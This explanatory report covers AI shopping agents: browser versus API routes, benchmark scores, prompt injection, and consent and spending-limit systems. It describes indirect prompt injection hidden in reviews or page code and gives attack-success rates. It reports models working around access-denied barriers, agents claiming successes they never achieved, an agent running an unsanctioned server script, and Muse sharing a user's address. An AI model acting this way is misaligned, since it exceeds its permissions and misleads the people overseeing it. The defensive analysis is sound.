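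Pages also change while the agent works. An advertisement may load just after the agent takes a screenshot and push the button down, so the click lands on the advertisement. The last size 9 may sell out between the cart and the checkout. The shop may redesign its menus from one week to the next. People cope with these changes without much thought, but an agent has to notice that the page no longer matches its last screenshot.

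Logins remain awkward for agents even with a password manager. 1Password warns that its Claude version may not work on sites where the user signs in through Google or another company, and that it doesn't support passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the user's device. The user also has to approve the request on a desktop computer, so an agent that reaches a login page overnight may have to wait until morning.

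Some pages also use designs meant to sway human shoppers, such as the cleaning kit in the cart, countdown timers, "only 2 left" labels and advertisements that look like search results. An agent has no reason to get tired or impatient, which should help it resist them. But a timer is also information about the deal, and an agent with a Friday deadline might give it too much weight. The first pair the model considers may be the advertisement at the top of the results.

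Finally, a website may present a CAPTCHA or block automated access, and OpenAI says that a cloud browser task may stop when this happens. But an agent that has learned to keep trying might look for another way in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models ran into barriers such as an access-denied message during office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its product safeguards. Persistence is useful when a menu is broken but unwelcome when someone has blocked access on purpose, and the agent has to tell the two apart from what is on the page.

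### Scores on live websites

Early scores for browser agents were too high. Many developers had reported their own results on an older benchmark, WebVoyager. When Xue, Qi and colleagues tested leading agents on a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), success rates dropped sharply. Except for Operator, many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

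Online-Mind2Web tests agents on 300 tasks across 136 popular live websites. Tasks that took a person up to 5 steps count as easy, those that took 6 to 10 as medium, and those that took 11 or more as hard. An agent based on Claude 3.5 completed 57% of the easy tasks, 20% of the medium ones and 15% of the hard ones, as would be expected if errors accumulate with each step.

The *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, run by Ohio State University's NLP group, has rules against two ways of inflating a score. Agents must start on the website that the task names, because an agent that starts from Google Search can end up on a different and perhaps easier site. Developers must also leave the agent's own messages out of the record given to the automatic judge, because the agent may report a success that never happened and the judge may count it as real. With these rules, the judge agrees with human graders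 85.7% of the time.

Scores have since risen sharply. Princeton University's leaderboard page for *SeeAct* lists 42% with GPT-5, a model from August 2025. By April 2026, a system called Browser Use Cloud had the best score, 97.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 93.0%, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a tracker of published results. Operator scored about 61%. The tracker ranks whole systems, so part of the rise comes from better software around the models.

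Steel.dev warns that the top systems used different judges, so their scores aren't directly comparable. If those judges are about as reliable as the one at Ohio State, which disagrees with people on one task in seven, a gap of four points between two systems means little. The rise from 42% to above 90% is much too large to dismiss as judge error. The rule about starting on a named website makes the test fairer but also removes the choice of shop, so the benchmark measures how well an agent uses a site and provides little information about how well it chooses one.

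### Scores on longer computer tasks

Dots and Muse have whole computers, so tests of general computer use are relevant too. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, involving files, spreadsheets, settings and creative software. Its maintainers run the agents themselves under consistent settings, which avoids some of the trouble with WebVoyager. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* shows that in August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the highest score among models without extra tools, at 86.0%, and Intelligence-Indeed Agent had the highest overall, at 90.2%. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* gives the human score as 72.4%.

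The successor, OSWorld 2.0, is harder. With partial credit for unfinished work, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% under strict grading, on a modified version of the tasks. The agent Simular Sai scored 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% when only complete success counted, and it cost $15.70 per task.

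Strict grading is closer to what a shopper cares about. An agent that finds the right shoes at the right price but sends them to the user's old address has completed most of the steps without getting the user the shoes. However, few purchases take 40 minutes, and OpenAI used a subset of the tasks that works without internet access. The low strict scores are better evidence about long projects, such as planning a family holiday, than about buying one pair of shoes.

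OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models in November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements, so current agents are probably somewhat better than these scores suggest. They can still fail. The Indian Express reports that dots failed a few times during the live demonstrations at their launch.

### Prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, someone writes text on a web page that an agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. For instance, a product review might tell AI agents to buy from a different seller. An attacker might also hide the text in the page's code, where human visitors won't see it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* distinguishes this from direct injection, in which users themselves try to override the developer's rules.

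The attack is possible because a language model takes in the user's request and the contents of the page in the same way, as a sequence of text or images. Training can teach it to follow the user and treat the page only as information, but nothing in the input forces it to. An ordinary shopping program doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't treat the text of a review as instructions. A browser agent can't ignore all instructions on a page, because it should follow some of them, such as "Select a size before adding to cart."

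Developers measure the risk by attacking their own models and counting how often the attacks work.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Gray Swan's attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |
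| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, without added safeguards | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, with added safeguards | 0% |

The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's system cards. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security company that collects attacks on AI systems. OpenAI used 1,810 of these attacks, covering computer use, coding and other tools. Anthropic may have used a different set, so we can't tell from the table which company's model is safer.

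The absence of failures is encouraging, but the test covered only 129 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of attacks, a true failure rate of about 2% could still produce no failures. Real attackers also choose the attacks that work, so they may succeed more often than a random sample would suggest.

Low attack success rates matter more for an agent that runs continuously. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an agent that met 100 of them would fall for at least one with probability 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 19%. TechRepublic notes that such percentages describe attempts in a test, not the chance of a real breach. Most web pages contain no attack, and few attackers are as persistent as OpenAI's automated one.

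To test repeated exposure, OpenAI sent dots 50,000 simulated emails, of which 16,600 were attacks. None of the attacks succeeded. Human testers, who impersonated coworkers and marketplace websites, among others, did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI then tightened its rules. It says the remaining attacks usually need a lot of preparation, along with either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

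### Why developers add limits

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent can access. An agent reading shoe reviews in a browser with no logins may do nothing worse than make a bad recommendation. But if the browser is signed in to the user's email and a shop with a saved card, an attacker could get private messages or goods bought with the card. Developers can't check every page in advance, so they limit what the agent can do.

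Some safeguards check what the agent reads and does. Anthropic's added safeguards scan incoming content for hidden instructions before the model processes it and separately block dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both. Other limits restrict what the agent can access. When OpenAI launched the cloud browser in July 2026, it could open only public pages, and a task stopped if the site required a login or a payment. OpenAI allowed sign-ins the following month. Developers also make agents ask the user before buying or sending anything.

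The strictest limits apply when nobody has assigned the agent any work. According to The Indian Express, a dot can't control its browser during its background research. It can still read the user's email through a connected app, and an email can carry an injected instruction as a web page can. But its connections are read-only, which limits what the instruction could make it do.

These limits also affect harmless errands. A dot doing background research can't look up the price of running shoes on a shop's website, even though the page is public and almost certainly safe. For tasks the user does assign, OpenAI's safety advice for the cloud browser in July began by telling people to use a connected app whenever one could do the job.

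## Acting through APIs

With a connected app, the agent doesn't have to use a web page, but it can only request what the API provides.

### From request to order

Each operation in an API has a name, a description and a set of named fields, some of them required. The agent's software gives the model the full list of operations as text. The model picks an operation and fills in the fields, the software sends the request, and the service returns either structured data or an error. The model reads the reply and picks its next operation.

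For the running shoes, the exchange might go like this:

| Request | What the agent sends | What the shop returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | "Running shoes", size 9, maximum $120 | 31 pairs, each with a price and a product number |
| 2. Create a checkout | The product number of a $112 pair | A checkout number, and a message that the address is missing |
| 3. Update the checkout | The user's address | Two delivery options: Monday for free, or Thursday for $9 |
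| 4. Update the checkout | Thursday delivery | A total of $121, and a status showing that the order is ready for payment |
| 5. Complete the checkout | A means of payment | An order number |

After request 4, the agent has to ask the user whether the $120 limit includes shipping. In the browser, it reached the same question after eleven turns. Using the API removes most of the work leading up to the question, but the agent still needs the user to clarify what the limit covers.

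When the shop designed the API, it chose which products the search covers, how many come back and in what order. It let agents filter by size and price but not by width. It also chose which delivery options to offer through the API, and may have left out collection from a store. The agent still decides what to search for, which of the 31 pairs suits the user best, and whether Thursday delivery is worth $9. If the user has wide feet, the agent can add "wide" to the search phrase and read the descriptions, but the search may ignore the word.

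Errors are usually easier to handle through an API than in a browser. The reply can name the missing field, whereas a web page may just outline a box in red. But a successful reply only means that the system carried out the request. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a find-and-replace command that can report success after replacing nothing. If an agent ordered UK size 9 shoes for a user who wears a US size 9, the shop would accept the order. The returned data may also include product reviews, which can contain injected instructions just as a web page can.

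### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common standard, developers have to write separate software to connect their agent to each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic originally developed, gives them one way to connect to different services. The service, or anyone else with access to its API, runs a program called an MCP server. The server lists the operations it offers, known as tools, and carries them out on request. The agent's software fetches the list, shows it to the model and sends the model's choice of tool to the server.

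MCP standardises how an agent finds and calls tools, but each server defines its own tools. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated shops to compare ways for agents to use them. Each shop's MCP server had its own function names, field names and result format. An agent could connect to all four in the same way, but then had to work out what each shop's terms meant.

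The shops also offered NLWeb, an extension of MCP in which every site accepts questions in ordinary language and answers in a shared vocabulary. Agents completed 64% of tasks through NLWeb and 62% through plain MCP, so the shared vocabulary made little difference to success. However, it roughly halved the text the model had to process.

### A common format for shopping

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for the data shops and agents exchange. According to PPC Land's *Google launches protocol for AI agents to shop across platforms*, it specifies fields for the buyer, items, quantities, currency, totals, payment methods and delivery address. The retailer remains the merchant of record, the company that legally makes the sale.

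Google launched UCP in January 2026, with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as co-developers. PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Stripe had published a competing standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. UCP's January release focused on checkout, payment and orders, and the April release added a product catalogue and a cart, according to a presentation by Handa (2026).

Under UCP, a shop publishes a profile of the capabilities it supports. UCP's *Core concepts* lists catalogue search, product lookup, carts, checkout, orders and account linking, among others. An agent can first read the profile to find out whether the shop accepts orders from agents. *Strabo* (2026) describes the five operations an agent can perform on a checkout: create, get, update, complete and cancel. Requests 2 to 5 in the shoe example follow this pattern. After each update, the shop recalculates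 the order and returns it in full, with a status and any messages about problems. When the status shows that the order is ready, the agent sends the payment details.

With a shared standard, an agent can buy from a second shop in the same way as from the first. Unlike an agent with only one retailer's API, it could search several shops, compare totals with shipping included, and try another shop if the first has no shoes in size 9. It may still be unable to use unusual features. A running shop's fitting quiz, for instance, would need an extension to the standard, and agents would have to support that extension.

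UCP's reach has been modest so far. In May 2026, Google offered UCP checkout only with select merchants, for products eligible in the United States, Canada and Australia. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration*, a guide for merchants, names Google as the first platform to go live. A shop that supports a standard can still refuse some agents. Handa's presentation lists Amazon and Meta among the companies involved in UCP, but Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse from shopping on its site.

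A company that hosts many shops can extend an agent's reach faster than the shops could on their own. Shopify runs an MCP server that lets agents search for products, build carts, check out and view order history. Developers can also use UCP with Shopify directly.

### The Walmart Agent Gateway

Walmart introduced its own connection, the Walmart Agent Gateway, on 21 October 2026. It is an MCP server that lets approved agents search for and buy products from Walmart and its warehouse chain, Sam's Club, according to UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for shopping via AI agents*. Tabassum and Brown report in *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* that assistants including ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse can connect.

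Walmart forbids agents to go beyond what the buyer intended, to access payment data or to use information the task doesn't require. The company says it will block agents from its website if they break these rules. If an agent buys something the customer didn't expect, the usual returns policy applies. Walmart also planned to add Agent Profiles in November, which would let customers set limits for each agent.

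Walmart says the gateway exists so that customers can buy through an agent without directly giving it their personal data or purchase history. This is an advantage over the customer website, where an agent that signs in can see the whole account even if it only needs to buy one pair of shoes.

Walmart probably has commercial reasons too. TechSpot's *Walmart prepares for a future where AI agents do the shopping* reported in May 2025 that retailers could lose customer relationships and valuable data if outside agents handled the checkout. Hari Vasudev, Walmart's chief technology officer in the United States, expected an industry-wide protocol that would let retailers send agents tailored product recommendations. Otherwise, Vasudev said, agents might scan sites on their own. The gateway lets Walmart decide which agents to admit and what to show them, whereas on its website it may not know which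 customers are using an agent.

Searching and buying are enough for the shoe errand. Returning the shoes, or complaining that they came in the wrong size, would require other operations.

### The same tasks by different routes

In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison using 812 tasks on simulated versions of a software-project site (GitLab), a map, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a Reddit-like forum. All the agents used GPT-4o. Steiner and colleagues gave agents 91 tasks in their four shops, such as finding the cheapest games console with certain features or completing a purchase. Their figures are averages over four models from 2025.

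The most recent of the three is *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments. They tested four models on 729 tasks in three business systems: ServiceNow's own, GitLab and ERPNext, which handles things like invoices and stock. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

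| Test | Route | Tasks completed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated websites, 2024 | Browser | 14.8% | $0.10 |
| | API | 29.2% | $1.20 |
| | Both | 38.9% | $1.40 |
| Simulated shops, 2025 | Browser | 57% | $0.52 |
| | MCP | 62% | $0.27 |
| | NLWeb | 64% | $0.10 |
| | Search engine built from the shops' pages | 68% | $0.10 |
| Business systems, 2026 | Browser | 69–80% | $0.43–3.97 |
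| | Fixed set of MCP tools | 33–39% | $0.11–0.58 |
| | API requests that the agent writes itself | 73–79% | $0.09–1.22 |

The simulated shops are the closest to the shoe errand. The browser agent took 23 steps and almost five minutes on an average task. The MCP agent typically made four to six searches and took about a minute. The difference in completed tasks was small, but on search tasks this measure gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Steiner and colleagues also report F1, which does. It combines precision *P*, the share of the agent's answers that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct answers that the agent finds:

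F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a product has four offers and the agent returns five results, three of them correct, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. The browser agent's average F1 was also 0.67, while the MCP agent's was 0.75.

Some of this difference may have come from better search rather than from the route. The MCP servers matched products to a request by meaning, while the browser agent had to use each shop's ordinary search box. A shop could add search by meaning to its website too.

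The results for carts and checkouts depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 completed all 15 of these tasks in the browser but only 11 through MCP, while GPT-5 completed 10 in the browser and 14 through MCP. On average MCP did better, with an F1 of 0.92 against 0.77. The browser was slightly ahead on vague requests, such as a compact keyboard for working remotely, with 0.63 against 0.59, perhaps because vague requests are hard to translate into fields.

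Many of the API agents' errors were about what to buy rather than how to buy it. When a purchase went wrong, the agent had usually picked the wrong version of a product. Sometimes it read "more than" or "less than" as "equal to", a mistake that a better API wouldn't fix. For example, an agent asked for shoes under $120 might search for shoes at exactly $120.

### Reliability and coverage

In the business systems, the fixed MCP tools did much worse than the browser, mainly because the tools lacked necessary operations. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 needed something that none of the 83 tools could do. In one task, the MCP agent was asked to order an iPad Pro from a company's catalogue. It found the item but had no tool for ordering it, so it created a support ticket, which didn't count as completing the task. The browser agent also failed this task, after getting lost in a page built from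 nested frames.

When Bechard and colleagues compared the routes only on types of task that all of them could do, the fixed tools still completed just 52–60% of tasks, compared with 70–79% for the browser, so missing operations weren't the whole problem. A tool for creating a record might accept only a handful of fields when the underlying API accepted dozens, so the agent could create the record but not fill it in as asked.

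The agent completed more tasks with a few general tools than with many narrow ones. On ServiceNow, it had 83 narrow tools and completed 11.5–18.5% of tasks. On ERPNext, it had just seven tools, but they could create, read or update any type of record, and it completed 56–69%. Bechard and colleagues used existing open-source servers without modifying them, whereas a retailer that builds a gateway for purchases would presumably include a tool for placing orders.

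Song and colleagues also measured coverage, by examining 100 tasks from their test. Fifty were impossible through the API alone. The API agent completed 33 of the other 50, or 66%. Its overall success was therefore its coverage multiplied by its reliability on the tasks that it covered:

0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33

A service can raise its API's coverage by adding operations. The forum's API initially had 18 operations, none of them for voting on posts. After Song and colleagues wrote 13 more, the API agent's success rate on the forum rose from 9.4% to 18.9%.

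An agent that acts through a partner's API can typically do fewer things than one that uses a browser, but it does them more reliably. Suppose an API agent can attempt 30% of a user's errands and completes 95% of those, while a browser agent can attempt 90% and completes 60% of those. The API agent completes 28.5% of all the errands, and the browser agent completes 54%. But the API agent may still seem better to its user, because it rarely fails at errands it starts and people tend to stop asking for things that an agent has said it can't do.

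The API route has also become cheaper relative to the browser. In Song and colleagues' test, it cost about twelve times as much as the browser. GitLab alone had 988 operations, and even a short description of each made the model's input very long. The API agent also took almost as many steps as the browser agent, averaging 7.8 against 8.4. The tasks that the API could do needed only 2.1 requests on average, but the agent used other steps to read documentation, fix mistakes and check its results. In the 2025 and 2026 tests, the browser cost more than the API routes with every model.

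### When agents choose the route

An agent that can use both an API and a browser can call the API where it works and use the browser for the rest. In Song and colleagues' test, such an agent had the highest success rate, and it used both in 78% of tasks. In one task, the agent had to delete negative reviews of a pair of running shorts, but the shop's API had no operation for this. The agent found the product through the API, then deleted the reviews on its page in the browser. The browser-only and API-only agents both failed this task.

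But agents often choose badly between the API and the website. In another task, an agent that could use both had to find the email address of the top contributor to a software project. One API request would have been enough, but the agent clicked through pages of contributions until it ran out of steps.

Bechard and colleagues calculated how much an agent could gain by choosing better between the browser and API requests it writes itself. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, 55 tasks succeeded only through API requests and 51 only in the browser. An agent that always picked the right route would have completed 89.1% of tasks. When the agent could use both, it completed 72.1%, slightly less than with either one alone. It used the browser for 82% of its actions, although its instructions said to prefer API requests for work with data. On tasks that involved filtering a list, it took 30 to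 50 browser actions to do what a few requests could have done. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did benefit from having both routes, and completed 83.0%.

Results from live websites also suggest that the choice matters. *HyWe* (2026) compared operating pages with a search route that finds information through queries and direct links. The search route is not exactly an API, but it also avoids most clicking. Of 100 tasks on 100 sites, both routes completed 44, search alone completed another 16, and operating the pages alone completed another 18. Choosing the right route for every task would therefore have raised success from about 60% to 78%. When both routes succeeded, operating the pages typically took 1.9 times as many steps as search and 6.3 times as long.

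Smaller models may not use the tools they are given. Fan and colleagues gave two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model the same MCP tools for desktop tasks. The version that reasons before acting improved by 4 percentage points, and the other got worse by 5.9. Even the reasoning version used a tool on only 55 of 309 tasks, though suitable tools existed for 230. Rewarding tool use during training raised it from 3% to 33% on spreadsheet tasks, but accuracy on new tasks didn't improve.

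The evidence on larger models is more encouraging. According to *OpenGCUA* (2026), letting a model choose between clicking and running commands at each step improved success and efficiency over clicking alone. Favoring the graphical interface isn't always a mistake. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a test of agents with both a graphical interface and a command line, GPT-6 Astra scored highest of four models and also made the largest share of its calls through the graphical interface (73%). One command can replace many clicks, though, so the share of calls only roughly indicates how much work was done through each interface.

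### Connections that agents make for themselves

So far, API agents have depended on someone else to choose which operations they can use. Dots, for example, has thousands of curated plugins. Muse can also build its own connection to any service with a public API, and it uses the browser for the rest. If agents can write their own integrations, their smaller range of actions through APIs might be temporary.

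Bechard and colleagues' results support this view. Their main API agent could write and run code, so it could send any request that the system accepted. It completed about twice as many tasks as the agent with fixed tools and about as many as the browser agent. When it ordered the iPad Pro, it first sent badly formatted data and tried addresses that didn't exist, then corrected both and placed the order. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average cost on ServiceNow fell from $0.78 to $0.44 when it could keep notes from earlier tasks.

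The improvement came mostly from the freedom to send any request. Bechard and colleagues also built an agent that couldn't run code and had just one general tool for sending API requests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 73.5% of tasks at $0.15 each. The agent that ran code completed 72.7% at $0.56, and the one with fixed tools completed 32.9% at $0.51. So when an agent can do less through a curated connection, much of the loss can come from the curation, even if the underlying API is broad.

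An agent that writes its own API requests can still do only what the API allows. On ServiceNow, administrators can temporarily act as another user with two clicks in a browser, but the agents that wrote their own requests never managed it. The feature depended on the browser's cookies, so the system reported success while nothing changed. Such gaps were rare on the business systems, but online shops may leave much more out of their APIs. In 2024, Song and colleagues noted that Amazon had no API for shopping.

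Where there is no public API, an agent might use a private one. Many web pages get their contents by sending requests to the company's own system. A product page, for instance, may request the price and stock separately. A program can record these requests and later send similar ones without opening the page. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes a system called Unbrowse that does this and shares what it finds with other agents. On 94 sites, it retrieved information in 0.95 seconds on average, compared with 3.4 seconds for an automated browser.

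Those times make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the 94 sites came from those the system had already learned and the timings came after two practice runs. On 20 new sites, learning the requests worked on 18 and typically took 8.2 seconds. Tham also works for the company behind Unbrowse. The tests covered only lookups, such as finding the number of stars on a software project, and a purchase is harder to get right and to undo. A company can also change its private API without telling anyone. Tham and colleagues acknowledge that using the method on sites that haven't opted in is a legal grey area.

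Writing an integration also gives an agent more capability without giving it more authority. Bechard and colleagues argue that the best way to control such an agent is through its credential, the key that identifies it to the service. If the key allows only reading, the service will reject an order however well the agent writes the request. Similarly, an agent may be able to write software for Walmart's gateway, but it still needs Walmart's approval to use the gateway.

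Limiting an agent's tools does not always limit what it can do. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with fixed tools created and ran a script on the server to get data that no tool was meant to provide. The fixed tools also made this work harder to audit.

Bechard and colleagues recommend that services offer through their APIs everything a user can do on screen. If services did this and gave agents the necessary keys, most of the trade-off between reliability and range would disappear. A company that sells business software has good reason to do this, because its customers pay for the system and want to automate it. A shop may prefer to let agents search and buy but leave the rest of the site to people, and an agent's ability to write its own code doesn't change that.

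## What an agent may do without asking its user

An agent that has found the right shoes and can order them may still need its user's consent. The user can consent in two ways. An approval covers one action just before the agent takes it, such as buying a specific $112 pair. A standing permission covers a class of actions in advance, such as buying any size 9 running shoes for under $120, and lets the agent decide which pair to buy and when.

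### Approvals and standing permissions

ChatGPT's prompts for connected apps offer both kinds of consent. Before it acts, ChatGPT may show a card that describes the app and the proposed action. According to OpenAI, the user can decline, allow the action once, or allow it along with future low-risk actions through the same account. For some personal accounts, the user can also choose "Always allow". Users and workplace administrators can choose a setting in advance too, though the options depend on the account and the app:

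| Setting | What ChatGPT can do without asking | What still needs consent |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing in the app | Reading information and making changes |
| Allow read actions | Read information | Making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Anything that counts as low-risk | Higher-risk actions, which ChatGPT may also refuse |
| Allow all actions | Everything available in the app | Nothing |

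People who keep approving the same request tend to want a standing permission. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that ChatGPT asks for confirmation every time it updates a page in Notion, a planning app, even though the user always says yes. The user proposes permissions that would cover one type of action, certain pages, or the next 30 minutes. Users of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, can already restrict a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

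A narrow permission runs out sooner, so the agent has to ask again, but a broad one may cover things the user didn't have in mind. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Muse to help sell some things on Facebook Marketplace, then complained that it had given his home address to someone for a sale he never agreed to. Robb had approved a message template that included the pickup address, and had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time". He expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address, but it sent the message to everyone who made an offer.

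Muse had the authority to do this, but Robb didn't want it done. He gave permission before he knew who the buyers would be, and he might well have refused if Muse had asked about a particular stranger.

### The rules in dots, Muse and Duet

Dots have built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, and users can write Custom Rules about which actions need approval, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Custom Rules can make a dot more or less cautious within limits. Sensitive actions such as changing a password or permanently deleting data require explicit consent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*.

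Custom Rules also can't lift the read-only limits on a dot's background research. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* adds that the dot can save private notes as it reads. If the user disconnects an app, the dot loses access to new information from it but keeps what it has saved. Users can't view or edit individual memories and can remove them only by resetting the dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks.

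Muse's users choose which apps it can connect to and how much access it gets. For example, they can let it read email but not send it. Muse also asks before taking sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, according to Meta (2026).

A second agent, Sentinel, enforces these settings. It runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart at the system level. According to SiliconANGLE, when Muse proposes an action, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorizes it. Sentinel then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. No action by Muse can reach the internet without Sentinel's approval. For the shoe errand, Sentinel would presumably let Muse search shops freely but ask the user before allowing the order.

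Keeping the approval check separate from the model matters because of prompt injection. If text in a product review makes the model buy from a different seller, the model may also fail to ask first. Anthropic uses a similar separation for Claude Duet, its always-on agent, which is in a research preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that an automated check outside the model assesses whether each action matches what the user intended. The approval card is also outside the model, so a malicious web page can't get Duet to approve its own request. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before dots act.

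Duet must ask for approval every time it makes a payment or creates an account, including during its background routines. It may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or get into someone else's account, even if the user approves. Users have less authority over Duet in these areas than they would over a human assistant.

A developer can also train the model to follow a rule, but training alone is less dependable. In July 2025, OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent would refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. It refused 89% of the time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). An earlier product, the version of Operator based on the o3 model, had refused 98% of the time.

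Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests telling a dot to keep personal information private, but warns that this doesn't restrict what the dot can access. To restrict access, the user has to change the app's permissions or disconnect the app.

### Buying something with ChatGPT Wallet

In the shoe errand, a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet would go like this:

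1. The dot gets the order ready and presents the merchant, the items, the total and the payment card.
2. The user reviews these details and approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint.
3. The card network issues a token, which is a substitute for the real card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
4. The merchant charges the token through its usual payment system, and the charge goes to the user's card.

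Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorized, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026). The record could help if the user and OpenAI later disagree about whether the agent had permission.

CIOL notes that a user who has approved a payment still needs the merchant to confirm the order. The last pair of shoes in the user's size might sell out before they approve the payment, or the shop's fraud checks might reject it because software filled in the checkout form.

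A dot can also pay with a card the user has saved on a merchant's website. This needs approval too, but Tom's Guide recommends giving the dot one spending rule that covers every payment method.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance by setting limits on spending, product categories or time periods. The dot would then buy things without asking each time. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that this would come with additional safeguards that build on the biometric checks and authorization records. OpenAI hasn't announced a date. Visa seems to expect a similar progression, since Fortune (2026) reports that it expects users to approve most agent purchases at first.

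Limits of this kind restrict what the agent can spend, but they don't specify what is worth buying. A user could allow up to $120 on running shoes before Friday, and the agent could stay within all three limits and still buy a pair the user finds ugly. CIOL mentions other difficulties, such as a preferred shop running out of stock or an unsuitable substitute. An agent could also treat the limit as an instruction to buy. Tom's Guide points out that someone who sets a $100 budget for a coffee maker doesn't necessarily want one to arrive tomorrow.

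### Spending limits and signed mandates

Walmart has announced pre-approved spending for purchases from its own shops. Under its plan for Agent Profiles, each agent gets a separate profile in the customer's Walmart account, so customers can tell the agent's purchases from their own. The profile appears when the customer first uses an agent to buy through the Walmart Agent Gateway. The customer must authorize it and can delete it at any time, UA.News reports.

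By default, the customer confirms every purchase. The customer can instead set a spending limit (Walmart's examples were $50, $100 and $200). An agent could buy the $112 shoes without asking under a $200 limit, but would need approval under a $100 limit. Walmart may still ask for confirmation of a purchase within the limit.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is meant to give shops and payment companies a common way to check that a user authorized the purchase an agent is trying to make. The user consents through a mandate, which is a cryptographically signed digital document. Anyone who receives the mandate can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

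The original version of the protocol has a mandate for each kind of consent. A cart mandate is an approval. The shop signs a list of the items and their price, which commits the shop to the offer, and then the user signs too. An intent mandate is a standing permission, for when the user won't be there to approve the purchase. It has an expiry date and describes in ordinary language what the user wants. It can also restrict the agent to certain merchants or products, or require that the purchase be refundable. A third document, the payment mandate, is for the card network and the bank. It records that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

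| | Agent Profiles | Agent Payments Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Purchases through Walmart's gateway | Any shop and payment company that supports it |
| Single approval | The customer confirms the purchase, by default | The user signs a cart mandate |
| Standing permission | A spending limit for each agent | An intent mandate with conditions and an expiry date |
| Who can check it | Walmart | Anyone who receives the mandate |

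A signed mandate is better evidence than a setting in one company's database, particularly when the company is a party to the dispute. If a user denies ordering shoes, the shop can produce the signature. However, the signature proves only what the user agreed to, which may not be what they meant. A mandate for "running shoes, size 9" would still be valid if the agent mixed up UK and US sizes.

### The same limits by either route

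These limits can apply whether the agent uses a browser or an API. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, works with a shop's existing checkout, without a plugin. A dot with a browser can therefore compare shoes at dozens of shops, but it needs the user's approval to buy from any of them. An agent that can use only Walmart's gateway, with a $200 limit, has far fewer shoes to choose from but can buy a pair without asking.

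This comparison assumes that the agent's developer also allows purchases without approval. An agent can act without asking only if the user, the developer and the service all let it. If *U*, *D* and *S* are the sets of actions that each of them allows without asking, the actions the agent can take unprompted are

*F* = *U* ∩ *D* ∩ *S*

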